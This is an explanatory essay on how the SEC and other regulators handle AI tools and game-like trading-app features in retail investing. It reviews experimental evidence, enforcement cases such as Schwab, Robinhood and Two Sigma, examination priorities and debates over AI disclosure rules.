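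In *Digital Engagement Practices in Retail Investing* (2022), the Ontario Securities Commission reported a randomized trial with 2,430 Canadians on a simulated trading platform. People who earned points for trading made 39 percent more trades than the control group, even though the points were worth almost nothing. People who saw a list of the most traded stocks made 14 percent more trades in those stocks.

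The UK's Financial Conduct Authority found smaller effects in *Digital engagement practices: a trading apps experiment* (2024). It randomly assigned more than 9,000 people to different versions of a mock trading app. Push notifications increased the number of trades by 11 percent, and entries in a prize draw increased it by 12 percent.

Both regulators assigned the features at random, so the features must have caused the extra trading. This is good evidence against the view that app design merely serves investors who have already decided to trade. But the participants were not risking their own savings, and people may trade more freely in a simulation. The trials also do not show how much an actual customer would lose over a year.

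Brad Barber, Xing Huang and colleagues studied real trading in *Attention-Induced Trading and Returns* (2022), using data on how many Robinhood customers held each stock. The stocks that Robinhood users bought most heavily each day underperformed by an average of 4.7 percent over the next 20 trading days. When Robinhood's service failed, trading fell most in stocks attracting a lot of attention, which suggests that its customers were especially drawn to them.

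The 4.7 percent loss is for the most heavily bought stocks, not for a typical Robinhood customer, since many customers did not own those stocks or held them for a different period. Robinhood also attracts inexperienced investors, who might chase popular stocks on any app. To address this, the study looked at how Robinhood displayed information. The app's "top movers" list mixed the day's biggest gainers and losers, and Robinhood users bought both heavily. The app's design was therefore probably partly responsible, though the study cannot isolate its effect as cleanly as a randomized trial could.

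*Attention triggers and investors' risk-taking* (2022), by Marc Arnold, Matthias Pelster and Marti Subrahmanyam, uses records from a broker that sent customers standardized push messages about stocks. Customers used more leverage, meaning more borrowed exposure, in trades they made after a message than in their other trades. Unlike the trials, this study shows people taking more risk with real money after a prompt.

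Together, these studies make it hard to dismiss the problem as speculation. If nearly worthless points make people trade 39 percent more, the points are influencing their decisions without giving them any information about the investments. A regulator can recognize this without knowing each investor's ideal portfolio. Broughel and Berlau's objection is therefore too strong. They argued that regulators cannot prove an investor has acted against his or her "true preferences" because regulators can never know what those preferences are.

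More trading does not by itself justify a new rule. Some prompts may help customers, for example by persuading them to invest idle cash or spread it across more companies. Even where prompts cause harm, regulators might be able to use existing rules, especially if they treat repeated prompts as recommendations.

The features in these studies also used simple technology. Points, prize draws and ranked lists do not require machine learning, and the leverage study used standardized messages. This supports Uyeda's view that rules should not single out AI, because a rule limited to advanced models would miss most of the features researchers have tested.

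### Tests of AI advice

For *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* (2024), the Ontario Securities Commission asked people to divide a hypothetical sum among investments after receiving a suggestion. It found no clear difference in how closely they followed suggestions from a human adviser and from an AI. If people generally behave this way, biased advice from a chatbot could be as influential as biased advice from a broker, and a chatbot can reach far more people.

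In *Biased echoes* (2025), Philipp Winder, Christian Hildebrand and Jochen Hartmann tested the quality of investment advice from large language models. Across four studies, the portfolios the models suggested carried more risk in several respects, including concentration in particular countries and industries, chasing recent trends, and higher fees. Instructions meant to correct these biases only partly worked. AI models have improved a great deal since then, so the size of the problem may have changed.

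The models gave risky advice even though no broker was paying for them to favor a product, so the risky advice did not depend on a conflict of interest. The 2023 proposal would have required firms to check their models for such conflicts, and a firm could have passed that check with a model that gave poor advice for other reasons. The existing duties of care fit this problem better because they concern whether the advice suits the investor.

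### Whether the rule would have worked

There is less evidence on Uyeda's question about effectiveness than on cost or harm. None of these experiments tested what happens when a firm eliminates or neutralizes a conflict. Removing a points scheme should remove the extra trading it causes. But the proposal would have left each firm to decide whether its scheme put the firm's interests first, so a firm might have kept the points and documented its reasons.

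The SEC did have some evidence that disclosure, the usual alternative, can lead people to make worse choices. It cited a 2004 experiment by James Lacko and Janis Pappalardo of the Federal Trade Commission, who showed mortgage customers how much brokers earned. The disclosure led more customers to choose expensive loans, because it turned them against brokers' loans even when those were cheaper. Mortgages are not securities, and a different disclosure might have worked better. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that investors will choose better once a firm discloses its conflict.

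Uyeda recommended investor testing to find out whether disclosures work. The same method could test a rule on prompts. A broker could randomly turn off trading prompts for some customers, show others a disclosure and change nothing for the rest, then compare the three groups' returns after costs. Trading apps already have the customers and data to do this, and the results would show how much money a narrower rule might save.

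## Enforcement and supervision without an AI-specific rule

On June 17, 2025, the SEC withdrew the 2023 proposal along with 13 others. Its notice, *Withdrawal of Proposed Regulatory Actions* (2025), described the proposal in a single sentence. The SEC said it did not intend to issue final rules, but it gave no view on the proposal's definitions, cost or overlap with existing duties.

The change in the Commission's membership is probably enough to explain the withdrawal. Gensler and Lizarraga, two of the three commissioners who had voted for the proposal, had left by then, and Republicans held three of the four occupied seats. Two weeks earlier, Atkins had told Congress that the SEC would consider "how rules overlap and how regulatory burdens build", as quoted in the law firm Seward & Kissel's *SEC Withdraws 14 Proposed Rules Impacting Investment Advisers, Investment Companies and Broker-Dealers*.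 This resembles Uyeda's complaint about duplication, but Atkins was talking about rulemaking in general.

The SEC also withdrew a proposal that would have required advisers to meet certain conditions before outsourcing some functions. It was technology-neutral in Uyeda's sense, because an adviser that outsourced work to an AI vendor would have had the same duties as one that outsourced it to a firm of human analysts. A preference for neutral rules therefore cannot explain why the SEC dropped it. The SEC seems to have wanted fewer new duties, whether or not they were specific to a technology.

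### Neutrality as the chairman's policy

Atkins has since adopted much of Uyeda's position. In March 2026 he told a roundtable of the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a body of US financial regulators, that the SEC's mandate to protect investors "is technology neutral" and that "misconduct remains misconduct, regardless of the medium". In the same speech, *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses AI and Capital Markets*, he also warned that prescriptive mandates "are not the answer to every emerging technology".

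Chairman Atkins said in May, in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, that firms must answer for what their AI tools do and tell investors how they use those tools. He said the SEC would not dictate which models firms use. He acknowledged that opaque models make it harder to understand how a firm reached a decision, and that errors could spread quickly if many firms adopt the same tool. He proposed no new duty to address either problem.

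The promise that firms answer for outcomes goes further than the law, because a broker that makes no recommendation has no best-interest duty and a speech cannot create one.

Atkins is also willing to write rules for a particular technology when he thinks the old categories fit badly. In the same May speech, he said the SEC should consider new rules on how the definitions of an exchange, a broker and a clearing agency apply to trading on blockchains. He wanted to give firms clarity and room to experiment, but the same reasoning could also justify adjusting old rules for a new technology to protect investors.

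### Cases under existing law

The best-known cases involving automated tools concern different kinds of misconduct, and only some of them bear on conflicts of interest.

| Case | Problem | Law used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwab (SEC, 2022) | Undisclosed conflict in automated portfolios | Antifraud provisions of the Advisers Act | $187 million, including a $135 million penalty |
| Robinhood (Massachusetts, 2024) | Game-like features and prompts to trade | State fiduciary rule for brokers | $7.5 million, which also settled claims over a data breach |
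| Delphia (SEC, 2024) | False claims about AI | Antifraud provisions and marketing rule under the Advisers Act | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions (SEC, 2024) | False claims about AI | Same as Delphia | $175,000 penalty |
| Two Sigma (SEC, 2025) | Known weaknesses in trading models | Antifraud and compliance provisions of the Advisers Act | $90 million penalty |

**Conflicts of interest.** The Schwab case is the strongest federal example in support of Uyeda's position. From 2015 to 2018, the firm told clients that it used a disciplined method to decide how much cash their automated portfolios held. According to the SEC's order, Schwab's own data showed that the cash would lower clients' returns under most market conditions. Schwab's affiliated bank lent out the cash and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients. The SEC needed no definition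 of "covered technology" to bring the case, and Schwab's payment was large enough for other advisers to notice.

But the SEC charged Schwab with misleading clients, not with having the conflict, so the case does not show that existing law would stop an adviser from keeping a similar arrangement that it properly disclosed.

The Robinhood case is the closest to the trading-app problem. In December 2020, Massachusetts alleged that Robinhood used features such as confetti animations and lists of popular stocks to encourage inexperienced customers to trade. A recent state rule had imposed a fiduciary duty on brokers who give advice or make recommendations. Robinhood challenged the rule, but the state's highest court upheld it in August 2023. Robinhood settled in January 2024 and agreed to change its digital engagement practices.

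This case partly supports Uyeda, because Massachusetts acted under a rule that does not mention AI or algorithms. But that rule is stricter than Reg BI, since a broker cannot satisfy its duty of loyalty merely by disclosing a conflict. No judge decided the main legal question, whether Robinhood's prompts were recommendations, because the court ruled on whether the state could adopt the rule and the case settled. The case is better evidence for a strong conduct rule than for the federal rules Uyeda considered sufficient.

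False or exaggerated claims about AI are known as AI washing. Delphia told clients that it used their data to make its AI better at predicting which companies would succeed, and Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The SEC found both claims false. The two advisers paid a combined $400,000 (EconoTimes, *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action*, 2026).

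While Uyeda was acting chairman, the SEC continued to pursue AI washing. In April 2025, it sued the founder of the shopping app Nate, alleging that he had raised more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed purchases that contract workers actually made by hand. The SEC relied on the general antifraud provisions of securities law, which apply to false claims about AI in the same way as to other false claims made to investors.

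These cases show that existing law can deal with lies about AI, but they provide very little evidence about how it handles conflicts of interest. Delphia misled its clients about whether it had the technology it advertised, whereas an adviser with a conflict may accurately describe a model that quietly favors the firm. SEC staff can begin an AI-washing case by reading a firm's website and asking the firm to prove its claims, but finding a bias in a model requires examining how the model works or comparing its recommendations with others it could have made.

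**Faulty models.** Two Sigma manages hedge funds that trade on computer models. Its employees had identified weaknesses in some of these models by March 2019, but the firm did not address them until August 2023. In the meantime, according to the SEC's order, one employee made unauthorized changes to more than a dozen models, and the firm made investments for clients that it would not otherwise have made. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts, in addition to the penalty.

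The Two Sigma case is good evidence that an adviser's existing duties cover the inner workings of a complicated model. The SEC did not have to show that the firm profited from the security weaknesses, because an adviser must look after its clients' investments whether or not it has a conflict of interest. The 2023 proposal might have helped investigators by requiring a log of changes to each tool, but the SEC designed it to find conflicts rather than poor security.

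All the cases took years to resolve. Schwab's misleading statements ended in 2018, and the SEC settled with the firm in 2022. Two Sigma settled almost six years after the first internal warnings, and Massachusetts took three years to settle with Robinhood. NASAA had predicted this kind of delay when it argued for the 2023 proposal. A rule requiring testing before launch might have prevented some of the harm, although firms could also have tested badly or ignored the results.

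The federal cases against Schwab, Delphia, Global Predictions and Two Sigma also all date from Gensler's time as chair. They show what an SEC keen to police financial technology could do with the old rules. When Atkins described the agency's work on AI misconduct in his March 2026 speech, he mentioned fraud schemes that use AI and exaggerated claims about AI products, but not conflicts of interest.

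### Examinations

SEC examiners inspect firms' records and question their staff, so they can find a conflict before any investor complains. Each autumn, the SEC publishes its examination priorities for the fiscal year that began on October 1.

For fiscal 2026, SEC examiners planned to look at automated investment tools, trading algorithms and AI. According to LexBlog, their checks would include whether firms' claims were fair and accurate, and whether firms' operations and controls matched what they had told investors. Examiners also planned to check whether the tools' advice suited each investor's profile, which is a question about the duty of care. The law firm Dechert, in *SEC Division of Examinations Releases 2026 Priorities* (2025), thought the priorities fitted an approach that regulates how firms use technology instead of the technology itself, which is very close to what Uyeda wants.

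The SEC published its 2027 exam priorities on October 23, 2026. It now calls AI "super intelligence" because a September 29 executive order required federal agencies to use that term (Hunter, 2026, *Six Takeaways From the SEC's 2027 Exam Priorities*). The term covers ordinary AI tools and does not imply that they are more capable than people.

In its announcement, the SEC (2026) listed advisers' conflicts of interest and "super intelligence" as separate areas of focus. Examiners will look at fee rebates, cash management and other ways advisers' incentives could bias their advice, according to *SEC's 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (Almazora, 2026). For brokers, they will concentrate on recommendations to roll over retirement savings or open a particular type of account, on whether firms consider reasonable alternatives, and on cost. Reg BI covers all of these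 matters, and none would require an examiner to ask why an app sent a customer a notification.

Hunter relayed an observation by the law firm Morrison Foerster that the previous year's priorities emphasized what firms claimed about their AI, while the new ones put more weight on how firms defend themselves against AI-enabled threats, such as a deepfake voice that orders a wire transfer. Those threats come from criminals outside the firm, whereas the 2023 proposal was about the firm's own incentives.

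On June 9, 2026, SEC examiners published a risk alert on ordinary conflicts of interest they kept finding among investment advisers. Some advisers had failed to tell clients that cheaper versions of the same mutual funds were available, according to Orrick's *SEC Division of Examinations issues risk alert to investment advisers* (2026). Others had recommended programs that move clients' spare cash into accounts that earn the adviser money, sometimes at an affiliated institution, without fully disclosing the conflict, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Issues Risk Alert on Investment Adviser Conflicts of Interest*.

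The cash programs resemble the conflict in the Schwab case. Four years after that settlement, examiners were still finding advisers who disclosed such arrangements poorly. Uyeda could fairly reply that the rule is clear and the advisers broke it, so the remedy is to enforce it. But the problem's persistence weakens the assumption that a legal duty alone is enough to control a conflict, especially one that is harder to see than a conflict over a cash account.

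### Conflicts that produce no case

Examiners visit only a small share of firms. Bureaucracy Times' *The SEC Published Its Priorities. The Budget Published the Odds* (2026), a blog post based largely on the SEC's budget request, gives these figures for investment advisers:

| Fiscal year | Share of advisers examined |
|---|---|
| 2020 to 2024 | 14 to 16 percent a year |
| 2025 | 13 percent |
| 2026 | 9 percent (estimate) |
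| 2027 | 11 percent (estimate) |

If the SEC examines 11 percent of advisers a year, an average adviser would go about nine years between examinations. The SEC chooses firms partly by risk, so a firm that has attracted tips or complaints can expect an examination sooner. But an adviser whose model has a slight, unintended bias may attract neither. The budget for examiners fell from the equivalent of 1,066 full-time staff in 2025 to 942 in 2026, with 952 requested for 2027.

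Enforcement has shrunk too. The SEC filed 583 actions in fiscal 2024, 456 in 2025 and 348 in 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). Its enforcement division lost hundreds of employees over two years, according to Law360's *SEC's Top Cop On Building A 'Nimble' Enforcement Division*. David Woodcock, who directs the division, does not measure success by the number of cases. The SEC returned about $731 million to harmed investors in 2026, nearly three times the amount from the year before.

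The totals cannot show whether firms are behaving better, because fewer actions could also mean fewer investigators or different priorities. The count also depends on how the SEC groups its work. In 2026, for example, two sweeps over allegedly misleading adviser filings raised the number of adviser cases. Woodcock's stated priorities are fraud, market manipulation, insider trading, false financial reporting and abuses of investor trust. WilmerHale noted that the SEC still brings Reg BI cases. But a broker whose software is accidentally biased is a less obvious target than one who lies to customers.

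The lack of federal cases is even less informative for trading apps. If a prompt is not a recommendation, an SEC lawyer has no best-interest duty to enforce, however much money customers lose. Uyeda said the SEC should act when it has evidence of a gap, but it will never find that evidence in enforcement records, because the conduct in the gap is legal. It would have to collect data from the apps or commission experiments like those in Ontario and Britain.

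Better tools may help examiners find hidden conflicts at firms that do have duties. The SEC set up an AI task force in August 2025 to develop tools for tasks such as choosing which firms to examine, and its new Office of Super Intelligence and Analytics should help staff spot anomalies sooner. Atkins said an algorithm's finding could not be the only basis for an enforcement action. These tools might partly replace the testing that the 2023 proposal would have required firms to do, but examiners will have less to analyze if firms keep no record of how they tested their models.

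### What companies tell investors about AI

The SEC has applied the same principle to companies that sell shares, whose duties concern disclosure rather than advice. The Investor Advisory Committee found companies' existing disclosures uneven and approved its AI recommendations on December 4, 2025. It wanted companies to define AI, describe any board oversight, and report material effects of AI on their internal operations separately from effects on consumers.

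Information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding whether to invest. Uyeda welcomed the committee's reliance on this test. Under it, a company would have had little to report if its use of AI did not matter to investors.

Uyeda's worry about defining AI has less force here than it did in 2023, because the committee wanted each company to explain what it means by the term, rather than have the SEC write one definition for everybody. This would help investors discover, for example, that one company's "AI" is a language model and another's is a set of fixed rules. But they could not easily compare companies that chose different definitions.

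Uyeda's objections to the other recommendations are stronger. He doubted that investors would learn much from disclosures about board oversight when responsibility is spread across a company or still changing. He also thought it would be hard to separate AI's effects from the rest of the business. If a company uses AI to write software, answer customers and set prices while also hiring and cutting costs, any figure for AI's contribution to profit will depend heavily on the assumptions used to calculate it. Requiring such a figure could lead companies to make the kind of exaggerated claims that the SEC punishes as AI washing.

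Uyeda's objection about boards also reflects his wider view of federal power. Earlier in the same remarks, he argued that Congress had left corporate governance to the states and that the SEC should not use disclosure rules to impose governance requirements. Investors who dislike how a company's board works can decline to buy its shares. They need to know how the board works to make that choice, which is the argument for disclosure, but Uyeda thought a mandatory statement might not give them useful information.

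Atkins was firmer in March 2026, saying that if every new technology led to new disclosure items, the volume of information could "do more to obscure than to illuminate". The SEC therefore relies on general requirements. Its staff had already applied these to AI in June 2024, when they said they would consider whether companies described their own risks instead of generic ones and had a reasonable basis for their claims about AI.

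Woodcock told Reuters in October 2026 that the SEC was reviewing what AI companies tell investors, according to EconoTimes. He said the agency's main concern was "accurate disclosures about material information", but named no companies. He also said AI could make scams cheaper and easier to produce in large numbers, and that brokers need procedures to protect retail investors from them.

The roundtable that Uyeda opened on November 9, 2026, dealt mainly with data. *SEC And AI* (Alois, 2026) reported that the panels were to discuss how market participants use AI and machine-understandable data, which software can interpret without a person's help, along with the risks and costs. The SEC also wanted to know how it could support the use of these technologies. Atkins told the meeting that AI depends entirely on the integrity of its inputs, according to *SEC chair calls for industry collaboration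 on high-quality data standards* (Bulusu, 2026). Better data would fix the algorithm in the SEC's 2023 example that favored a firm's own funds because it used outdated costs for rival funds, but it would not fix a model that a firm had trained to increase its own revenue.
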